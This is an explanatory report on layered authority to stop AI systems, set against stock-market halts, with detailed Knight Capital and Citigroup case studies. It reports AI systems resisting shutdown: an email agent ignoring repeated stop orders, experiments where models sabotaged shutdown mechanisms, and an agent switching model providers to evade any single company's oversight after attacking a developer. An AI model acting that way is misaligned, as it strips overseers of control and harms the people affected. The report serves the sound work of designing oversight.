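# Layered stop authority over AI: developers, compute providers, governments and the missing cross-border layer

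## What a layered stop is and who could make one

A layered stop is an arrangement in which several parties at different levels can each halt or restrict an AI system. The layers are the developer that built the system, the compute provider whose machines run it (a cloud service or data-centre operator), the national or regional government and, in principle, an international body. A stop is any act that halts or restricts a system's training, testing, internal use by the developer or service to customers. Stops vary in size, from a developer closing one customer's account to a government ordering a model offline.

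The subject became political in 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through tools, accounts and networks with little human direction, were behind a series of hacking incidents. US legislators responded with bills for "kill switches", which are mechanisms prepared in advance to cut off a system at once. Stock markets are the closest working model, though a loose one, because they have long divided a comparable job between the trading firm, the exchange and the whole national market.

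### An agent that kept deleting email

The programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog a chat between a user and OpenClaw, an agent working on the user's email. The user asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and told it to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete every old message that wasn't on a list of mail to keep.

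Those orders went to the model, the part of the agent least able to guarantee a halt. An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program, called a harness, which sends the model instructions, reads its replies and carries out the actions they request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a long legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, emphasizes this division. A model asked to send an email can only produce a request, and the program that holds the account does the sending. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, whereas revoking the program's access to the mailbox works whatever the model produces next.

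Experiments partly support this. Perez cites a test by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages. These set-ups were artificial, and the rate of resistance was about 16% on a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, but even that is too high for a stop that depends on the model agreeing to shut down.

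The user could have closed the program or revoked its access to the mailbox, which would have stopped the deletions and little else. The email company could have locked the account. The model's developer could have refused requests from that customer or withdrawn the model from everyone. A compute provider could have disconnected the group of chips running the model, which would also have cut off any other customers those chips were serving. The data centre's operator could have cut power to the building. Any of these steps might have saved the remaining mail, but they differ widely in how much they would have disrupted people with no connection to it.

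The person or business that sets an agent to work, whom lawyers call the deployer, sits below the four layers and often has the quickest and narrowest stop. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a company kill switch that revokes the agent's digital credentials and isolates it from the rest of the network. The switch sits outside the harness so that the agent cannot disable it.

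### How a frontier model runs

Understanding the larger stops requires some knowledge of how a developer builds and runs a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. To set them, the developer passes enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the weights little by little until the results improve. This is called training. Running the finished model is called inference. Chips load the weights, take in a request and compute a reply one fragment at a time. For an agent, this cycle repeats with every step of the task.

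Halting training leaves existing models in service, while halting inference cuts off customers but lets training of a successor continue. Some researchers want to build this separation into hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of UC Berkeley describe a pause of perhaps ten years, enforced by chips that run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Factories would stop making training-capable chips like those in the Stargate facility in Texas, where, according to Holliday, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

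Few customers hold the weights of a frontier model. They send requests over the internet to servers in a data centre, often owned by a separate cloud company, and get text back. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* argues that this makes a stop fairly simple, since nearly all current AI sits in third-party data centres and someone can disconnect the user or shut the site. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) is more doubtful, because AI systems use many data centres around the world, with backup systems that save the work when one fails. Both can be right, because cutting off one customer is easy, but a whole service is hard to shut down when it is built to keep running through failures.

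Copies are a worse problem, because weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI already runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Shutting down such a device remotely also requires access to it and an owner who doesn't tamper with the shutdown mechanism. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, included this limit by applying its "full shutdown" to only those derivatives of a model that the developer still controlled.

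The agent's program, or harness, is harder to stop than the model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when the first company cuts it off. At least one deployed agent has already used models from several companies. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how an agent whose owner was unknown published an attack on him after he rejected its code for a software library. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active afterwards on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that nobody had claimed it. Its operator later came forward anonymously and explained, in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the agent ran on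 a virtual machine and switched between model providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true, but measures that fall short of a guarantee can be more useful than this suggests. A program that changes models still needs its accounts. If GitHub had closed this agent's account, the agent could not have kept posting from it by changing models, at least until someone opened another account.

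### Who holds each switch

Perez lists six places at which someone can halt a running agent. Every one of them leaves something going.

| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's links to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry or find another route |
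| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The model, and the chance to restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Developer | The program, with its earlier requests under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data-centre operator | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

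A halt at any of the six does not undo messages already sent or payments already made. Governments hold almost none of these switches directly, so they normally issue a stop order, a legally binding instruction that somebody else carries out. A cross-border stop would bind developers and compute providers in several countries at once, but no body can order one today.

The right to stop an AI system and the means to do so often sit with different parties, or with nobody. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of these. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or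 agents. The percentages are rough because reported incidents are not a fair sample of all incidents and AI models did the classifying. The split still matters for drafting laws, because a stop order has no effect if its recipient cannot halt the system.

Existing rules do little about either shortage. Of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, seven contain a binding stop requirement, and none in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes covering part of that gap with kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips, and checks at the data centre on the kind of work the machines are doing.

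### The CSET framework

In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave policymakers a scheme for choosing among these switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes each stop by its intervention level, its intervention owner and the action the owner takes. The intervention level is the part of the technology where the stop happens, from chips and buildings up to the software and networks through which an agent acts. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can execute a shutdown. The intervention owner need not be the company that developed or owns the technology.

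Every level allows both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or cut the links among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. A hardware stop is therefore not necessarily more disruptive than other stops, since disconnecting one chip may affect far fewer people than withdrawing a model from all its users.

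Which action fits depends on the incident. Against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped a test environment without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader stops together, with more coordination, and the danger may justify more disruption. Before anyone issues a shutdown order, they want answers to these questions:

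- Where is the incident coming from?
- Which mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, would halt it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that mechanism, and how can the authorities reach them?
- How will anyone evaluate the intervention and verify that it worked?

For the mailbox, the answers take seconds to find. The deletions come from a program with access to the user's account, the user can withdraw that access, and they know it worked when messages stop disappearing. With an escaped agent, nobody may know the origin, which makes it hard to tell who can switch it off. A victim can still defend itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. It could keep the agents out of its own systems but had no way to switch them off.

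### What stock markets do, and how far the comparison goes

Trading has three kinds of halt. In a firm halt, a trading firm blocks its own orders. Knight Capital, a US firm, failed to do this for forty-five minutes in 2012. In a venue halt, a single exchange suspends trading. The New York Stock Exchange may do this over a technical glitch, according to Fidelity. A market-wide halt stops every exchange in a national market. Under the US rules set out in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, trading halts for 15 minutes. A 20% fall at any time ends the trading day. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* notes that markets outside the United States run their own systems.

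| Trading stop | Who makes it | Nearest AI layer | Nearest AI stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm halt | The trading firm | Developer | The company restricts or withdraws its own model |
| Venue halt | One exchange | Compute provider | A cloud company suspends an account or disconnects chips |
| Market-wide halt | All exchanges in one country, under a common rule | National or regional government | Stop order |
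| No equivalent | Nobody | International body | Cross-border stop |

The match between an exchange and a compute provider is the weakest in the table. A listed share has a home exchange, and when that exchange halts the share over pending news, the other US exchanges follow. An AI agent has no equivalent home, because its program and its model ordinarily run on servers operated by different firms, sometimes more than two. Unlike shares, software can also be copied, so a copy of the weights may keep running on someone else's machines after the developer has withdrawn the model everywhere it has control.

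Stock market trading halts take effect automatically when an index that everyone in the market can see falls far enough. No comparable number measures the danger from an AI system. The regulated company often judges for itself whether the trigger, the condition that permits or requires a stop, has been met, and Perez adds that a capable system may corrupt the evidence. Trading halts also have a set end, after fifteen minutes or the next morning, whereas no AI instrument in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a return to service.

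### Stop time, reliance and overlapping authority

Cases as different as a trading loss and a runaway agent need some common measures. The most basic is stop time, the interval from the start of the harmful activity to the moment the stop takes effect:

stop time = detection + decision + execution

Detection ends when somebody notices the harm, decision ends when somebody able to act chooses to, and execution ends when the activity has stopped. In the mailbox case, the user had noticed by 6:00 and gave an order by 6:01, but execution failed.

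Deciding to stop a machine can take up most of the delay, even when the stop itself is instant. Perez describes an escalator at a station near Boston that trapped a man in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the button, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but faster machinery does not explain the quicker stop.

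AI companies face the same delay. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers get 30 minutes to verify an alert. OpenAI also said it is building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. The 30 minutes are for the decision and begin only after an alert. Another way to save that time is to make access expire automatically. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials, so that an agent loses access unless somebody renews it.

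Reliance means that one layer needs another layer's detection, information or action to make its own stop work. A government that orders a model offline relies on the developer to carry out the order. It may also rely on the developer for the grounds for the order, because regulators are only starting to build the capacity to evaluate models. Deployers cannot inspect a model, so they too depend on what the developer tells them. Some reliance is unavoidable because the party that can best see the danger may not be able to stop the model, but every handover adds to the stop time.

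Authority overlaps when two or more bodies may stop, or refuse to restart, the same system. If one body is slow, another can act, but each also has a reason to wait for the other. Under a South Korean law on digital services, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown from another agency, the provider or the user to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. Perez doubts that such widely dispersed power could meet a real emergency, but also sees difficulties in giving one body all the authority. That body would need a way to contact every party able to carry out a shutdown, a sequence for the shutdowns, and a way to confirm that each had taken effect.

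## Knight Capital in 2012: forty-five minutes without an effective stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight was a broker and a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at quoted prices), and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The faulty trading started when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and went on for about 45 minutes, although people at Knight and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) noticed it within minutes.

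The fullest account of the morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, closed its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The exchange's side comes mostly from newspapers.

### One server out of eight

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program called SMARS. It split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100. The system had to count the shares as they were bought, or it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

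Power Peg, an old function of the router, once had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to earlier in the router's code and never retested Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

Nothing did for seven years. Then the NYSE announced a program for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched the function on.

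From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The same flag now sent an order to the new program on seven servers and started Power Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC argued that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the episode. That may be optimistic, since it isn't obvious from an email about a disabled function that the function is about to run, but staff would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate.

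At the open, 212 customer orders carrying the flag went to the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system recorded when each order was complete but didn't pass this on to the router, so the router kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades for each customer order and nearly 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, having sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

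### Why Knight did not disconnect the router

Senior staff saw the problem developing when the market opened. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account. If the final $6.65 billion in positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even with a much slower start, an automatic block at $2 million would have ended the trading almost immediately.

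The limit blocked nothing, because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades and relied on a person to watch the screen. It didn't show the limits, so the viewer had to know them already. It also raised no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

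Knight's router did have a price control, which kept each order within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The control didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 did. Even if it had applied, it would have been a poor defence, because a router can send a million unwanted orders at reasonable prices.

The technology of the time allowed automatic stops. Knight already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups, where they shut down trading that exceeded profit-and-loss limits. Other traders were baffled that the router had nothing similar. Howard Tai of the consultancy Aite Group told Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch as a last resort. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, said he would have been surprised if the faulty trading had lasted even a minute or two.

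The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It did not find that Knight was physically unable to disconnect the router. Without clear guidance, the staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. Two people told Bloomberg News that the staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened.

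One attempted repair made things worse. Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, a natural response to trouble on the day of an update. But those servers still held Power Peg, and without the new code, incoming orders with the flag activated it there too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

It is unclear how much this added to the loss, because the order gives neither the time of the repair nor a figure for the extra damage. Trading volume is a rough clue to the timing. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared NYSE volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days and found it 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. We would expect a peak almost half an hour in if the fault had spread to more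 servers, but other traders reacting to strange prices could have contributed, so the volume figures can't date the repair.

Disconnecting the router, SMARS, would have worked even if no one knew the cause. Knight could also have kept much of its business running, because SMARS carried roughly 1% of trading in US-listed shares, against 10% for the firm as a whole. Customers whose orders went through SMARS would have had to wait or go elsewhere, but Knight ended up telling clients to send their orders elsewhere anyway.

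A similar failure in October 2011 had already cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated automatic price quotes from it on the Monday morning. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send orders by mistake. Its compliance reviews had the same weakness. They mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

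### What the exchange saw and did

The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the first call at about 9:35. Officials on the trading floor wanted to know why dozens of stocks were swinging, and Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the source. An exchange can see which firm sent an order but not why, so the NYSE was relying on Knight for an explanation that Knight didn't have.

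Accounts differ on how the trading ended. The Journal's unnamed sources said the NYSE called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. The SEC's order mentions no such decision and describes Knight as having stopped sending the orders. Both could be true, since an exchange can block orders only on its own market and Knight's router was sending orders to several venues. If the Journal's sources were right, the NYSE could have shut Knight off from its market all along but spent much of the 45 minutes calling the firm first. By late September, according to Markets Media, the four biggest US exchanges were prepared to set up kill switches that would trip when a member firm's trading passed a preset limit.

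The exchange had one automatic defence, the single-stock circuit breaker, which pauses trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. Regulators had introduced these breakers after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Knight was trading 154 stocks by mistake, but Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* lists five that paused: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. The NYSE nevertheless maintained that its breakers had operated normally, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

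The exchange was probably right, because the breakers respond to price and most of the prices didn't move far enough to trigger them. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions during the glitch moved by about 4%. Knight had spread its erroneous orders over so many stocks that the typical one's price looked only slightly unusual.

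Some stocks moved much more. The SEC counted 37 in which the price changed by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A share can drift that far over 45 minutes without moving enough in any short interval to trip a breaker, which may explain why so few of the 37 paused. Gradual drift hardly explains Wizzard Software, which rose from the previous day's close of $3.50 to $14.76. Wizzard isn't among the five stocks that Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak list, and they don't say why.

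More trading pauses would have had limited effect. A circuit breaker halts trading in one stock for everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong, and leaves the faulty firm connected. With one stock paused, Knight's router could have kept trading the other 153.

The exchange also undid some of the damage afterwards by cancelling trades at prices 30% or more away from the day's opening price. It reviewed trading in 140 stocks, but the cancellations affected only six, which left Knight with nearly all of its losses. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have spared it from some of the mistaken trades, but failed to get one, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). The exchange was following strict guidelines that regulators had set after the flash crash, when market makers said that confusion over which trades would stand had prevented them from trading. The guidelines gave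 other traders some certainty.

### Why a market-wide halt could not catch it

Knight's errors barely moved the main share indexes, so they never came close to triggering a market-wide halt. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was up about 0.25% at 12:45 that afternoon (KALW, 2012), and the S&P 500 closed down 0.3%. Today, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 would halt trading.

The index-based trigger did not fire mainly because Knight was buying and selling at the same time. Its buying pushed some stocks up while its selling pushed others down, and these movements offset each other in an index. At the end, the $3.5 billion of purchases and $3.15 billion of sales left a net position of only about $350 million. Many of the affected companies were also small, so they had little or no weight in an index of large companies. Even if Knight's router had only bought, the trigger would not have fired, because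 it responds only to falls.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved this. An index trigger measures distress across the market, but the distress here was in one firm's accounts. A threshold low enough to be triggered by Knight's trading would also have halted the national market on many ordinary days.

The SEC had no faster tool of its own. On the day, a spokesman said the agency was monitoring the situation and in continuous contact with the NYSE and others. A 2010 SEC rule had already made brokers responsible for controlling their own access to the market, and the agency penalized Knight fourteen months after the incident.

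In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to study the order closely because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on what the rule required.

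The fine was less than 3% of what Knight lost that morning. Within a week, the company had needed a $400 million rescue that gave outside investors most of its ownership. It's hard to argue that a bigger fine would have produced a quicker stop, because Knight already had every financial reason to disconnect. It lacked a connected limit and an instruction telling somebody to act.

### What each minute cost

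Knight first put its loss at $440 million, which Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, translated into roughly $10 million a minute. The firm later raised the figure to $461.1 million, as Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported. Taking the SEC's round number:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

If losses had run evenly, a stop after *t* minutes would have saved $460 million × (45 − *t*) ÷ 45.

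| Stop after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |

The NYSE reportedly made its first call about five minutes in. On these figures, disconnecting the router then would have saved about $409 million, almost nine-tenths of the loss.

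The assumption that Knight lost money at an even rate is weak, because trading was uneven and much of the loss came later. Market volume was much further above normal at 9:58 than in the first few minutes. Popper reported that Knight appeared to have lost the money when it sold overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices, and Goldman Sachs bought the accumulated shares only at a discount. The loss therefore depended on the size of the position Knight had to sell as well as on how long the router had been running.

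Both problems suggest that $409 million is too low an estimate of the saving. A slow start would have left Knight with less than a ninth of its eventual position after five minutes, and a smaller position is usually cheaper per share to unwind. Some of the most extreme prices may have come early, which would reduce the saving. But it would fall below half of the total loss only if Knight had lost more than $230 million in the first five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with volume that peaked at 9:58.

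## How trading rules divide stop authority among firms, exchanges and the whole market

Knight Capital was already legally required to block runaway orders when it failed to stop its own. The requirement comes from Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, a little over a year before Knight's router malfunctioned. The rule gives the broker the first chance to stop bad orders. Exchanges can also cut off one member or pause trading in one stock, and some halts bind every exchange in the country.

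### What a broker must block

The SEC wrote the rule because some brokers had given up the ability to stop their customers' orders. Every order sent to an exchange carries the identifier of a member firm. By 2010, brokers were lending their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds, who could then send orders straight to the exchange. In "naked" access, nobody checked these orders on the way, and the broker might not have known they existed even though it was legally responsible for them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US share trading by volume.

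The SEC illustrated how fast an error could grow with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person watching a screen is too slow to stop such an error, so the rule requires checks before an order reaches the exchange. The broker's software must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset financial limit. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

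SEC staff ruled out two weaker designs in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker can't send a bad order and then try to cancel it, because the order might be filled first. It also can't scramble the order and count on the exchange being unable to process it. These staff views don't have the force of a rule, but a broker would be unwise to ignore them.

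The SEC estimated that the checks would initially cost 1,375 firms about $114 million in total, roughly a quarter of what Knight lost in one morning. Small brokers objected that the checks would slow their orders and lose them business. The SEC conceded that some might have to merge, but it required the checks anyway. Knight's loss makes the expense look worthwhile, though the case also shows that firms don't always build the controls required of them.

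### Who may hold the controls

Paragraph (d) of the rule places the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". As the SEC staff read this, the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and must be the only party able to adjust them during the day. An affiliate can't hold them for the broker. The broker may use software from an exchange or an outside vendor, but it must investigate for itself whether the software works and can't rely on the exchange's assurances alone. It may also install the controls on a customer's premises if it can ensure that the customer doesn't interfere with them.

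The rule has one narrow exception. A broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker take over specific regulatory controls, such as blocking someone who may not trade a particular share. It can never hand over financial controls, such as spending limits. For example, when a large broker passes on orders from a smaller one, the smaller firm may know the people placing them and be better placed to check whether they are allowed to trade. The large broker must first investigate the smaller firm, then sign a contract that names the controls being handed over. It must keep reviewing the smaller firm's performance, and it remains responsible if the controls fail.

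The rule is unusually clear about reliance. A broker may rely on someone else's software, and in limited cases on someone else's knowledge of the client, but it must set its own financial limits. A similar rule for AI would let a developer use a cloud company's shutdown tool only if the developer controlled the settings, and the developer couldn't blame the cloud company afterwards.

Exclusive control is a problem when the firm holding it doesn't understand what is happening, as at Knight. Some firms also find it easier to let somebody else decide, a failing still found by FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists among its examples firms that let an exchange or trading system set their financial limits without the firm's involvement.

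Brokers usually trade on several exchanges at once, which makes software borrowed from an exchange harder to use, because it can count only the orders sent to that exchange. The SEC staff therefore require the broker to coordinate its separate controls, and they allow it to divide its total limit among the exchanges. A broker with a $10 million limit and four exchanges might assign $2.5 million to each. This keeps it within its total limit, but it could reach the limit at one exchange while most of its total allowance remains unused at the others.

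### Kill switches at the exchanges

Two months after Knight's loss, the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology, with the morning of 2 October set aside for error prevention (SEC, 2012). BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* reported that people in the industry disagreed over whether brokers, exchanges or both should be required to have a way to shut down trading, and that some executives warned against a switch that tripped too easily. One proposal would have required every exchange to track each member's exposure automatically and cap it, with no opting out.

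The executives had reason to worry, because a firm may buy shares on one exchange while selling similar shares on another, and a position that looks alarming at the first exchange may be mostly harmless overall. If the first exchange cuts the firm off halfway through, the firm is left with only one side of the trade and exposed to the kind of risk the switch was meant to prevent. A high limit avoids such mistakes but lets a faulty program trade more before it is cut off.

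Agreement was slow. In late 2013, the exchanges were still working towards a consensus on a kill switch, according to Global Custodian's *Exchanges Address SEC Concerns on Technology Glitches*. What they later wrote into their rulebooks was milder than the 2012 proposal. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.19, added in 2020, is a good example:

| Question | Answer under NYSE Rule 7.19 |
|---|---|
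| Who sets the limits? | The trading firm, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades if the trading firm allows it |
| Who trips the switch? | The exchange's software when orders pass a limit, or the firm by instruction at any time |
| What happens next? | The response chosen in advance: a warning, a block on new orders, or a block plus cancellation of existing ones |
| Who lifts the block? | The exchange, but only with the consent of the trading firm and of any clearing firm it has put in charge of limits |

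Firms can choose whether to use these tools, which the exchange intends as a supplement to a broker's own controls. This fits the market access rule, since the broker controls the settings. It also makes the exchange's switch less independent than it looks, because a broker that sets a foolish limit in its own software may well enter the same one at the exchange. The SEC staff also let a broker raise a limit after it has tripped, as long as the broker follows its procedures and records its reasons. A stopped firm can therefore restart itself unless a clearing firm has a say in the decision.

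### Halts that bind every US exchange

When important news about a company is about to come out, the exchange that lists its shares can declare a regulatory halt and announce it over the data feed that all US exchanges share. The other exchanges' rules then require them to stop trading the shares until the listing exchange lifts the halt. But when an exchange closes because of a technical fault, the others can stay open. On 8 July 2015, for example, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for more than three hours, and investors kept trading its listed shares elsewhere.

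The advantage of having the listing exchange coordinate a halt is clearest when trading resumes. If each exchange chose its own time to reopen, the first to do so would set a price with only some of the buyers and sellers present. Global Custodian reported that the exchanges had agreed in principle to let primary markets, meaning the listing exchanges, coordinate both halts and resumptions.

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in November 2014, deals with the exchanges' own technology. Exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading systems must test their systems, keep backups and promptly tell the SEC about serious faults. The regulation improves detection and recovery at the places where shares trade. It doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router.

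Since April 2013, price bands have kept trades in each share close to its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The current thresholds for halting the whole market took effect in the same month.

The government can also stop trading directly. US law lets the SEC suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days, or all stock trading for up to 90 days unless the President disapproves. These powers suit a suspected fraud or a national emergency, but they are of little use against a faulty program that can do its damage before the SEC decides to act.

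### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader on a London desk of the American bank Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. Two UK regulators later reconstructed the order almost minute by minute. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains its fine, gives the fuller timeline. Citigroup settled, so no court tested the findings.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the order software's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the software prepared orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

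The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed, which was down. Without a price, the software used −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. A warning for baskets over $100 million also appeared, but because of the same missing data, it showed a message that the basket's value could not be found instead of the value itself. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent.

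That warning was one of 711 in a single pop-up box that showed 18 lines at a time. Most were "soft" blocks, which the trader could override, and the trader overrode all of them without scrolling down. "Hard" blocks, which no trader could override, removed the largest orders. The trader then clicked OK on a final box that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
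|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order software | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Total entered by mistake, including $1.4 billion sold | 349 | $444 billion |

Blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the $58 million the trader intended. The bank was also lucky that the trader chose an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day. A program built to sell immediately would have done far more damage in the same time.

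Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order, and Citigroup installed one eleven days after the accident. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and left it there for two years.

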